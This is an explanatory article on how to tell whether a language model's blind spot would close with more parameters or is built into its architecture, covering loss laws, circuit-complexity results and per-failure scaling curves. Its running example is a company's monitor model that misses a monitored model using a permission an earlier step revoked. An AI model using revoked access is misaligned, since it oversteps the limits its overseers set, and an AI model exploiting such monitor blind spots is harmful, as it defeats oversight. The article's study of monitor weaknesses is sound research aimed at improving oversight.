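# Experimental designs for separating parametric from architectural limits in language models

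## What is the difference between a parametric and an architectural limit?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Models of every size have blind spots, types of input on which they fail systematically. Some blind spots are parametric limits, which more parameters would remove without changing the architecture (the design of the network) or the training recipe. Others are architectural limits, which no number of parameters would remove while the architecture stays the same. The two look alike in a model's outputs because both produce the same wrong answer repeatedly.

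Suppose a company runs a monitor, a model that reads another model's output or actions and flags errors or misconduct. The company can choose the monitor from a model family, whose members share an architecture and training recipe but have 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. The monitored model carries out long administrative jobs in which permissions change many times, and it occasionally uses a permission that an earlier step revoked. All four monitors miss this error, although the larger ones are better at nearly everything else. The company could train a version with 256 billion parameters, but wants to know first whether it would catch the error.

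The case is realistic in that related models do tend to fail in similar ways. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) sorted two model families' wrong answers to mathematics problems by type of failure. In the Qwen2.5 family, the most common types made up much the same share of the errors from 1.5 billion parameters to 72 billion. The total number of errors could still change with size. On the MATH benchmark, with no worked examples in the prompt, the 32-billion model solved 42.1 percent of the problems and the 72-billion model solved 63.2 percent. The mix of failures would stay stable if every type shrank in proportion, so the resemblance between the company's four monitors does not settle what a fifth would do.

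### Two claims about interventions

Both definitions are claims about what would happen if someone changed one thing and left the rest alone. If the blind spot is parametric, a bigger network of the same design, given the same kind of training, would catch the revoked permission. If it is architectural, no increase in size would be enough, and only a different design could help.

One larger model that succeeds is enough to show a parametric limit, provided that only the size changed. Failures by larger models cannot prove an architectural limit, however many are tested, because the next size up might succeed. Success with a different architecture does not prove one either, since the new design may need fewer parameters than the old one to learn the task. An architectural limit is a claim about all sizes, so proving it takes a mathematical argument, and experiments can only make it more or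 less plausible.

A small network can also have a parametric limit when it has enough capacity to represent the answer. Expressivity is the set of functions an architecture can compute for some setting of its weights (parameters), and learnability is whether training on a given mix of data finds such weights. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on mixtures of tasks and found that the narrower ones failed at some tasks they had the capacity to solve. They call an improvement "learnable via data scaling" if the smaller model would catch up with the larger one given unlimited data, and "learnable via model scaling" if it never would. More parameters remove the failure in both cases, but where more data would also remove it, the company can choose between them, and the bigger monitor may be the more expensive option.

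### Tokens, layers and the loss law

A tokenizer, a fixed procedure outside the network, cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each an identifying number. The language model receives these numbers rather than letters. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them further. The length of the lists is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Increasing either one adds parameters.

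Layers differ in how they carry information from one token to another. An attention layer computes, for each position, a weight for every earlier position and uses these weights to mix the information from those positions. A recurrent layer processes the text in order and updates a fixed-size memory at each token. Most current language models are transformers, which use attention. Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent ones.

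Training lowers the loss: the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

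Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer with only N parameters. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

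The first published constants were inaccurate, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With their unrounded values, the parameter term is about 0.36 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.22 for 4 billion, 0.14 for 16 billion and 0.08 for 64 billion. Each fourfold increase in parameters reduces the term by about 38 percent.

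E is not a reliable measure of the architecture's limit. The formula assumes that the parameter term shrinks to zero as N grows. If text contained a pattern that transformers cannot follow at any size, the loss from that pattern would remain, and the fit would count it as part of E, together with the unpredictability of language. The data also constrain the fits only loosely. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, constructed an artificial data set on which two curves, both within 1 percent of the best fit, gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 74.6 at 300 times the range of the data. On four published sets of training runs, estimates from curves that fitted at least as well as the standard one differed by factors of 14 to 146.

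The loss is an average over all text, so a rare error hardly changes it. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed flat as models in two older families, OPT and Pythia, got larger, while their loss kept improving. The paper leaves open whether the cause is specific to those models or a broader architectural constraint.

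### Compute and IsoFLOP runs

FLOPs are the arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs.

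An IsoFLOP set is a group of training runs that have the same compute budget but divide it differently between model size and data. The table shows three ways to divide 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, with the loss calculated for each from the corrected constants.

| Parameters | Training tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 80 billion | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2.61 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
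| 4 billion | 5 billion | 0.22 | 0.59 | 2.63 |

The smallest model in a set has too few parameters, the largest is trained on too little data, and the best one lies between them. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such sets at nine compute budgets, fitted a parabola to each and used its lowest point to estimate the best model size. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on most tests. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) calls the IsoFLOP method arguably the most widely adopted of the three in the Chinchilla paper, but finds systematic biases in the parabola fits.

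When models are trained with equal compute, the larger ones see less text. If a 4-billion-parameter monitor then misses an error that its 1-billion-parameter relative catches, short training is a likely explanation for the blind spot. Training every model on 20 billion tokens creates a different problem, because the data term stays at 0.36 whatever the model's size, and the loss curve levels off at a floor unrelated to the architecture.

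### Causes that fit neither definition

The most ordinary of the other causes is a lack of training examples. If the training text rarely shows someone using a revoked permission, the monitors may never learn to detect it, even though their architecture could represent the rule. Larger models can learn rarer tasks, so increasing size may also help, but the direct remedy is more examples.

The tokenizer can also cause errors, and because models in a family usually share one, these errors can persist at every size. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) tested ten open models of 270 million to 30 billion parameters by asking them to replace marked words in news articles. Sometimes a model produced different tokens that spelled the same word, such as "February" without its original leading space. These phantom edits occurred at all sizes, and the paper concludes that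 added capacity does not systematically fix them. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a model that was merely copying the word could make the same swap, and the largest model tested was of moderate size.

The claim that a tokenizer causes a failure needs a separate test. In the counting experiments of *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), lists of random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as the comparison lists. Every model counted the random strings more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points, whereas they should have been harder to count if the number of tokens were the problem.

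The training objective could also be the cause. Suppose the company trained its monitors to reproduce the verdicts of human reviewers, and the reviewers overlooked revoked permissions too. Training would then penalise a monitor for flagging them. A larger monitor would imitate the reviewers more closely and still miss the error, and changing the architecture would not help either.

Finally, a model may compute the right answer but fail to express it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered YES to every item, while a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, recovered the correct verdict about 90 percent of the time. This is a failure of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has.

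### What counts as the same architecture

Real model families seldom keep the same architecture as they get larger. The transformers that Hoffmann and colleagues trained had 8 layers at 44 million parameters and 47 at 16 billion, so the bigger networks were deeper as well as wider. Depth also changes unevenly with size. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters both have 28 layers, those with 4 and 8 billion both have 36, and the one with 32 billion has 64. In the older Qwen2.5 family, depth falls from 36 layers at 3 billion parameters to 28 at 7 billion, according to the model list in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

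Depth matters because each layer can build on the computation of the layer before. For some problems, a fixed number of layers is enough only up to a certain input length. One such problem is state tracking, which means following a sequence of updates to the end, as in the example of the revoked permission. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate that 32 layers suffice for a formal version of the task on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers on strings of up to 440,000. A researcher who keeps the depth at 32 layers may find an architectural limit on long inputs, while another who switches to an 80-layer model in the same family may see the failure disappear and call it parametric. They disagree only about whether models of different depths have "the same architecture".

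Width can also move the boundary. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can solve several graph problems if its width grows in proportion to the input. A claim about an architectural limit is therefore incomplete without the properties held fixed (the number of layers, the width, the type of layer) and the input length it covers.

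Models in the same family can also differ in architecture. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes four dense models, which use the same layers for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The mixture-of-experts model has 26 billion parameters but activates 3.8 billion per token, so its position on a size scale depends on which number is used. The smallest Gemma 4 model also has a different ratio of short-range to long-range attention layers from the others. If one such model has a blind spot and a larger one doesn't, size is only one possible reason.

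### Three meanings of "will close with scale"

People who say that a blind spot will close with scale may mean that it closes at some size, however large. This claim only denies that the limit is architectural. They may also mean that it closes at a size someone will actually build, or that the next model won't have it, which is what the company with the monitors is asking about.

A limit can be parametric even when adding enough parameters to overcome it is impractical. Suppose the 64-billion-parameter monitor misses 40 percent of the revoked permissions, the company would accept 20 percent, and the miss rate falls as a power of the parameter count N. The limit is parametric whether the exponent is 0.5 or 0.05, but the number of parameters needed is very different. With an exponent of 0.5, the 256-billion-parameter version misses 20 percent. With an exponent of 0.05, it still misses 37 percent,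 and halving the original rate takes about a million times as many parameters.

A parametric limit that only models with more than 10 trillion parameters can overcome is, for the owner of a monitor, as permanent as an architectural one, because such models cost too much to build. Hoffmann and colleagues projected from their IsoFLOP runs that a 10-trillion-parameter model trained at the best ratio of size to data would need 292 trillion tokens and 1.75 × 10^28 FLOPs, about 30,000 times the compute used to train Gopher. Their fitted loss law put both figures almost five times higher.

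The next model may also fix a blind spot for reasons other than size. Qwen3.5, the successor to Qwen3, alternates attention with recurrent layers, so a company that upgrades from Qwen3 changes the architecture along with the parameter count. The upgrade could remove an architectural limit of the old design, and the company would know that the problem was fixed but not whether the limit had been parametric or architectural.

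## What can theory rule out before any experiment is run?

A proof about expressivity covers models of every size and all possible weights, so more data or better training cannot overcome a limit it establishes. Two such results matter most for language models. If a widely believed conjecture holds, transformers of fixed depth cannot do the hardest kind of state tracking on inputs of unlimited length. Recurrent models with a fixed-size memory cannot retrieve any given item from earlier in a text of unlimited length.

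### Circuits, TC0 and NC1

Theorists usually compare transformers with Boolean circuits, networks of gates that turn input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length n.

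TC0 is the class of problems that families of threshold circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however large the input length n is. Their gates may have any number of inputs, and their size may grow as a polynomial in n, such as n². NC1 circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each, but their depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, so doubling the input length adds a constant number of layers. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists think NC1 is the larger class, but nobody has proved it.

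*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) collects proofs that transformers of fixed depth fall inside TC0. The proofs replace each layer with a shallow circuit. The hardest part is attention, which computes weighted averages over up to n positions, but circuits with majority gates can add n numbers in a fixed number of steps. A fixed number of layers therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth. The proofs assume arithmetic with a number of bits proportional to log n, about enough to number the positions. The weights enter the circuit as constants, so the result holds for any values that training might produce.

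### The shell game with five objects

In the shell game, someone swaps cups two at a time and the player has to say where each one ended up. The order of the swaps matters. If three cups start in the order A, B, C, swapping the first two positions and then the last two gives B, C, A, while the reverse order gives C, A, B. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, point out that a short program can pose the same problem when its lines swap the values of five variables and the model has to predict what one of them holds at the end.

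With two cups, only the number of swaps matters, so a circuit can take a shortcut and count them all at once. TC0 circuits can also use more elaborate shortcuts for three and four cups. With five cups, the game is as hard as any problem in NC1. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC1 can be translated into a shell game with five cups, and a TC0 circuit can do the translation.

Everything a fixed-depth transformer computes is in TC0, so if one could play the five-cup game correctly at every length, the game would be in TC0. By Barrington's theorem, the rest of NC1 would then be in TC0 too, and the two classes would be equal. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer exists.

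Merrill and colleagues' intuition for the result is that attention cannot fully respect the order of the updates when it combines information from many positions at once. A transformer could apply one swap per layer, but it would then need as many layers as swaps.

### Recall with a memory of fixed size

The opposite limit can be proved without relying on a conjecture. Suppose a recurrent model reads m arbitrary bits and only then receives the position of the bit it must report. There are 2^m possible strings. If the model's memory holds b bits, it has at most 2^b possible states, so when m exceeds b, at least two strings must leave it in the same state. For any position where those two strings differ, the model gives the same answer for both, and one of the answers is wrong.

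Written reasoning does not help once this has happened, because everything the model writes after reading the text depends on the same state. Putting the question before the text helps, because the model can then store only the relevant bit. An attention layer avoids the problem by keeping a record of every token, but this takes more memory. Merrill and colleagues calculate that over 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer stores 485 times as many numbers as one of their recurrent layers.

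That recurrent layer stores about 553,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8.8 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so by the counting argument a single layer could store up to about 530,000 arbitrary tokens. A model of this type that forgets a name after 10,000 tokens has not reached the theorem's limit. The layer's usable capacity is much lower because each of its 30 memory units adds items into one table, under keys with 96 dimensions. At most 96 of these keys can be mutually perpendicular, and further items interfere with those already stored.

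The memory also grows with the model, so for any given m, a wide enough recurrent model has room for all the bits. The failure is therefore parametric by the definitions used here. It is architectural only if the memory has a fixed size or the text has unlimited length.

Counting bits also assumes finite precision. In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) prove a recall limit that holds even for memories that store exact real numbers. In their task, a model predicts noisy measurements, each of which depends on an earlier input that the model must find by its content. Recurrent models whose gates are simple linear functions keep making avoidable errors at a constant rate, however wide they are, so for a given depth their limit is architectural in the strict sense. Giving the gates an S-shaped response removes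 this limit, but the models then need exponentially more width than standard attention to do equally well.

### Other layers

Some recurrent models can play the shell game at any length, since they apply the updates one at a time and need to remember only the current arrangement. Whether a model can do this depends on the exact form of its update. Two well-known recurrent designs, S4 and Mamba, are confined to TC0 like transformers. The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid are not confined this way, because a coefficient β in their memory update can range up to 2 instead of 1. The update multiplies the old state by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and the layer computes β from the input. When k points along (1, −1), a β close to 1 replaces two stored values with their average, losing their difference, while a β close to 2 swaps them.

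Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3.5 uses the version without the extra factor, so a company that upgrades its monitor from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 does not get the kind of recurrent layers the proof covers.

Hybrid models can combine state tracking with recall. Merrill and colleagues define a task called state-based recall, in which five variables point to positions in a long list of bits, a series of swaps exchanges the pointers, and the model reports the bit that the first variable ends up pointing to. A hybrid can track the pointers with its recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention, or look up all five bits first and then track those. A purely recurrent model runs out of memory as the list grows, and, if TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer fails as the number of swaps grows.

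### More depth or more width

A transformer can also avoid this limit by adding relatively few extra layers. Two consecutive swaps are equivalent to a single rearrangement, so one layer can combine all the neighbouring pairs in the sequence at once. Sixty-four swaps become 32 rearrangements, then 16, and after six rounds only one is left. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n updates, where the brackets mean rounding up. Their construction for a looped model, which reuses the same layers, takes about twice as many, counting a layer each time it is used.

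The formula guarantees 64 updates with 32 layers and 262,144 with 80. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which are too high because they omit the rounding. The paper's other main result concerns graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a network contains a path between two points. By the paper's calculation, 80 layers suffice for 2.1 billion points, but the construction also adds n³ blank tokens to the input, where n is the number of points. That is 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion.

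Width is far less effective. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows as a polynomial in the input length. To see how the two resources compare in practice, they trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, up to 1,024 steps long. One group had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each shape they took the best of several training runs and recorded the furthest position at which accuracy was still at least 95 percent. With n for that position, d for depth and w for width, the fitted lines were:

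d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7

Doubling the length requires about five more layers, whereas doubling the width adds only about seven steps. The table gives the depth or width that these lines imply for three lengths.

| Updates tracked | Layers needed at width 512 | Width needed with 6 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 16 | 840,000 |
| 300 | 24 | 190 trillion |

The last two widths are rough estimates, because they lie far outside the measured range and the width line is based on only four points. They still show how much a network's shape can matter. By the usual estimate of 12w² parameters per layer, tracking 100 updates takes about 50 million parameters in the deep network and 50 trillion in the wide one. A company that enlarged its monitor only by widening it would see almost no progress and could easily mistake this for an architectural limit.

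If the measured slope held for real model families, going from Qwen3 8B to Qwen3 32B, which adds 28 layers, would multiply the trackable length by about 57. Going from Qwen2.5 3B to Qwen2.5 7B, which removes eight layers, would cut it to a third, before counting the small gain from extra width.

Some problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, seem to require long chains of steps that no parallel method can shorten. Even transformers of logarithmic depth cannot solve these problems unless another widely believed conjecture is false.

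### Written reasoning

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) can read its own results back in, so it is no longer limited to one pass through its layers. In the shell game, it can write down the arrangement after every swap. Each step requires only the previous arrangement and the next swap, so n steps are enough for n swaps. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

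Taking a number of reasoning steps proportional to log n doesn't let a model solve problems outside TC0. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the model writes 2 log₂ n symbols from a two-symbol alphabet. There are then only n² possible transcripts, or about a million 20-symbol transcripts for an input of length 1,024. A circuit can contain a copy of the checking machinery for each transcript, test in parallel whether the model would have written it, and accept if any valid transcript ends in "yes". This circuit is only two gates deeper than the circuits that check single steps.

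For a larger alphabet, the number of transcripts is still polynomial in n but enormous. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^50 transcripts. The theorem also holds for real vocabularies, but it gives little idea of what a model can do with ten tokens of reasoning on a text of ordinary length.

Which resource limits a model therefore depends on its design. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) shows this for one family of problems, questions that break down into a tree of smaller ones, such as which US state's highest mountain has the lowest elevation. Under standard conjectures, a transformer of fixed depth, a recurrent model with a fixed-size state and a transformer with log n reasoning tokens all fail once the trees are large enough. A transformer without reasoning tokens succeeds if it has about as many layers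 as the tree has levels. The recurrent model needs a state that grows with log n when the inputs arrive in a convenient order, and with n when they arrive in the worst order. A transformer that writes out its reasoning succeeds with n tokens, but it has to produce them one after another.

An architectural limit on a monitor's immediate verdicts may therefore disappear when the same weights can reason before answering. But in a job with 1,000 role changes, the monitor would have to write on the order of 1,000 intermediate states, which won't fit in a budget of a few dozen tokens.

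### From a theorem to a real blind spot

The state-tracking theorem covers only tasks as hard as the five-cup game, and tracking the company's revoked permissions may not be that hard. If each log entry grants or revokes a named permission, the permission's current status depends only on the latest entry about it. Attention can find that entry in a fixed number of layers, however long the log is, so a monitor that fails on such a log has some other problem. The task becomes as hard as the five-cup game if at least five employees hold different roles and the log contains instructions such as "Alice and Bob exchange roles", because the effect of each exchange then depends on all the earlier ones.

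The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without bound. For any maximum length, some transformer is deep enough to track the state, so the theorem cannot by itself explain a failure on a log of a particular length. It suggests that accuracy should collapse beyond a certain number of updates, and that deeper models should handle more updates before this happens. If the monitor misses exchanges in logs that contain only three, the limit on state tracking is almost certainly not the reason.

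Even on long inputs, the theorem rules out only perfect accuracy. It allows a model that follows 99 percent of logs correctly and fails on the most complicated ones, which might satisfy a company. Theory leaves open how many of the logs that occur in practice are hard.

It is also only a conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that it was still open whether TC0 contains all problems solvable in polynomial time, which include all of NC1. That same month, Nag (2026) proved in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* that certain depth-two threshold circuits need nearly n³ connections to compute a particular function. That function is probably far harder than the shell game, and a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would have to cover every fixed depth and every polynomial size.

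Progress in the field has since become hard to predict. In November 2026, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judged that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that even a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close to him. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported that AI had also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had used since 1999 to argue that certain problems have no fast algorithm.

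A proof that TC0 equals NC1 would probably make little difference to a monitor, because the circuits that showed it might be far too large to matter at realistic lengths. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a similar case. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

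One version of the state-tracking limit does not depend on a conjecture. If a transformer's arithmetic uses a constant number of bits, as it does on real hardware, the transformer can compute only functions in AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones, which is equivalent to the shell game with two cups. But the same reasoning shows that such a model cannot determine whether a long string has more ones than zeros, which transformers do well at ordinary lengths. The limit is therefore of little use for explaining one particular failure, because at extreme lengths it applies to nearly everything a model does.

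Proofs that a network *can* do something have the opposite weakness, because training may never find suitable weights even if they exist. Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments are encouraging on this point. Their formula guarantees only 16 updates for a 24-layer transformer, while the line fitted to their measurements gives about 300 for trained models, so training can find much better solutions than the proven construction. However, those models were trained only on rearrangements of five objects, with the correct arrangement supplied as a training signal at every step. A monitor is trained mostly on ordinary text, where long sequences of exchanges are rare and nobody writes down the state after each one.

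## How is a scaling curve drawn for each type of failure?

A scaling curve plots loss or error against parameters, training tokens or compute. The loss over all text and the average score on a benchmark can both improve smoothly while one type of failure does not improve. BLiMP, a test of English grammar, has 67 categories of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. Raising one category from 50 percent to 100 would raise the average by only 0.7 points. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) compares the average with the scores on some of the hardest categories.

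| Category | SmolLM2 135M | SmolLM2 1.7B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 67 categories | 80.0 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| "Ever" and similar words with "only" | 44.0 | 63.2 | 61.3 | 63.8 |
| Reflexives in a moved phrase | 33.7 | 53.6 | 55.0 | 49.6 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 33.5 | 38.4 | 62.3 | 57.6 |
| Questions about part of a subject clause | 45.4 | 42.1 | 56.4 | 49.9 |

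The average rises with size in both families, but the larger Llama-3 model does worse than the smaller one in three of these four categories. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern when averaging scores for vocabulary, grammar and meaning. In the OLMo-2 family, the average rose from 0.65 at 1 billion parameters to 0.71 at 13 billion, while the grammar score fell from 0.82 to 0.81.

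To draw a separate curve for each type of failure, researchers define the types, test a series of models of different sizes on a fixed set of items, score the results on a continuous scale and fit each type separately.

### Types and items

Researchers should define the types of failure before they look at any results. Wu and colleagues, who wanted to find typical mistakes rather than measure trends, defined theirs afterward. They had GPT-4o-mini attach up to five labels to each wrong answer and then merged similar labels. Such labels can't give an error rate. If 40 errors are labeled "lost track of a quantity", we still don't know how many problems the model could have made that mistake on. To make those problems countable, researchers have to define each type by a property of the input. For the company's monitors, a type could be "logs in which someone uses a permission that an earlier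 step revoked", which the company can count before any monitor reads them.

Sorting items by results can also create a false trend. A small monitor will miss some logs by bad luck, and the next monitor will tend to do better on those logs whatever its size. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) grouped benchmark questions by how badly smaller models had done on them. Performance on the hardest questions fell with scale and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. These opposite trends can cancel in the average and leave a flat curve, so the grouping is informative, but grouping the questions by content would have been safer.

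Inserting the errors deliberately avoids both problems. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly solved school mathematics problems containing one of five kinds of flaw. They divided each model's accuracy with the flaw by its accuracy without it and fitted a line for each kind of flaw. For every tenfold increase in model size, this ratio rose by 0.194 for wrong calculations, 0.065 for changed units, 0.031 for skipped steps, 0.026 for false claims attributed to the problem's author and 0.006 for irrelevant additions.

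These slopes are weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models came from seven providers and the researchers had to guess the size of several. Each test also used only 100 problems, so an accuracy of 90 percent has a standard error of 3 points. The slope was lowest for irrelevant additions, but these barely affected even the smallest models, so larger models had almost no room to improve. The smallest models' failure rate therefore matters as much as the slope.

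Another safeguard is to set some items aside. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) formed hypotheses about two skills, knowledge and coding, on one group of test sets and checked them on another. A company that tries many definitions of its blind spot will probably find one with a striking curve, and it can use a second set of logs to check whether the pattern is real.

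### The models

The models on a scaling curve should differ in size and as little else as possible. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how strongly small agents tend to repeat a tool call that they have just seen fail. Within a family, the larger model had the weaker tendency in both test environments. Across families, two models of similar size could differ by several nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). The paper also split the tendency into two parts and found a difference that a single curve would have hidden: larger models copied less from the context but did not read the error message any better.

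The mix of training data should also stay the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models of different sizes and training lengths fall along one curve when their performance on a task is plotted against their overall loss. The curves differ greatly between tasks, do not always rise, and hold only for a fixed data mix. If the company's 64-billion-parameter monitor had seen a larger share of security logs than the others, its result would belong on a different curve.

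Few published families have enough members for a reliable fit. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by fitting 30 families together. Each family has its own starting level for a skill, but all families share the same slopes for model size and training tokens, so a single model is enough to place a new family. Assuming shared slopes is awkward for a blind spot, because the company wants to know whether this family improves at the usual rate.

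### The score

Accuracy depends only on which answer is most probable. Suppose the four monitors give the answer "violation" probabilities of 2, 10, 25 and 45 percent on a typical log with a revoked permission. If the company counts a flag only above 50 percent, all four score zero and the blind spot seems unchanged. A continuous score, such as the logarithm of the probability, shows steady improvement across the four monitors.

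Loss on the correct answer can mislead in the opposite way. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* reports that loss on MMLU improved proportionally about 48 times as much as accuracy. On arithmetic, accuracy improved about four times as fast as loss. Loss can improve more than accuracy when a model gives more probability to all the listed answers, right and wrong, because it has learned what kind of answer should come next. A safer measure is the logit margin, the difference between the scores a model gives to two possible answers before it picks one.

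The test also needs logs without violations, because a monitor that becomes more likely to flag any log will score better on revoked permissions even if it gets no better at recognising them. If each log with a violation is paired with an otherwise identical log in which nobody revoked the permission, the company can measure how much the margin differs between the two.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, connect the continuous score to accuracy in two steps. They first fit loss as a function of compute, then fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy. On MMLU, the conversion also worked for OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models they had left out of the fit.

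### Relative scaling laws

Held and colleagues assume that the error on each type of input falls as a power of scale:

E(F) = αF^(−β)

F is the compute (or the number of parameters or tokens), α sets the level of the error and β is the rate at which it falls. To compare a type of interest with a baseline, they divide one error by the other:

E_type(F) / E_baseline(F) = γF^(Δβ)

Here γ = α_type/α_baseline is the initial disparity, and Δβ = β_baseline − β_type is the difference between the two rates. If Δβ is negative, the type of interest improves faster and the gap narrows. If it is positive, the gap widens, and if it is zero, the ratio stays constant. Held and colleagues interpret the sign only when it is significant at the 5 percent level in a bootstrap test, which repeats the fit on random resamples of the data.

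A type of failure can become less common with scale even when the gap widens. Suppose the monitors' overall error falls with an exponent of 0.10 and their error on revoked permissions with an exponent of 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the overall error by 21 percent and the permission error by 11 percent, so the ratio of permission error to overall error grows by 12 percent. The company therefore needs β_type as well as Δβ. The formula also has no constant term for errors that never disappear, so a good fit does not guarantee that the decline will continue.

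To measure such trends, Held and colleagues trained 255 transformers with the Qwen 3 architecture, in IsoFLOP sets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. The largest budget is enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens. They trained 85 models on each of three text collections: CommonPile (openly licensed and public-domain material), DCLM Baseline (filtered web pages) and Nemotron-CC (web pages plus machine-written paraphrases).

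Differences between academic subjects shrank on all three. With Nemotron-CC, the loss on MMLU questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 for science and technology and from 3.16 to 1.61 for humanities over the full range of compute. The ratio of humanities loss to science and technology loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which corresponds to a Δβ of about −0.05. The table gives the paper's reported gaps relative to science and technology at the lowest and highest compute budgets.

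| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% → within 5% | 16% → within 5% | 19% → within 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → none |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → none | 8% → none |

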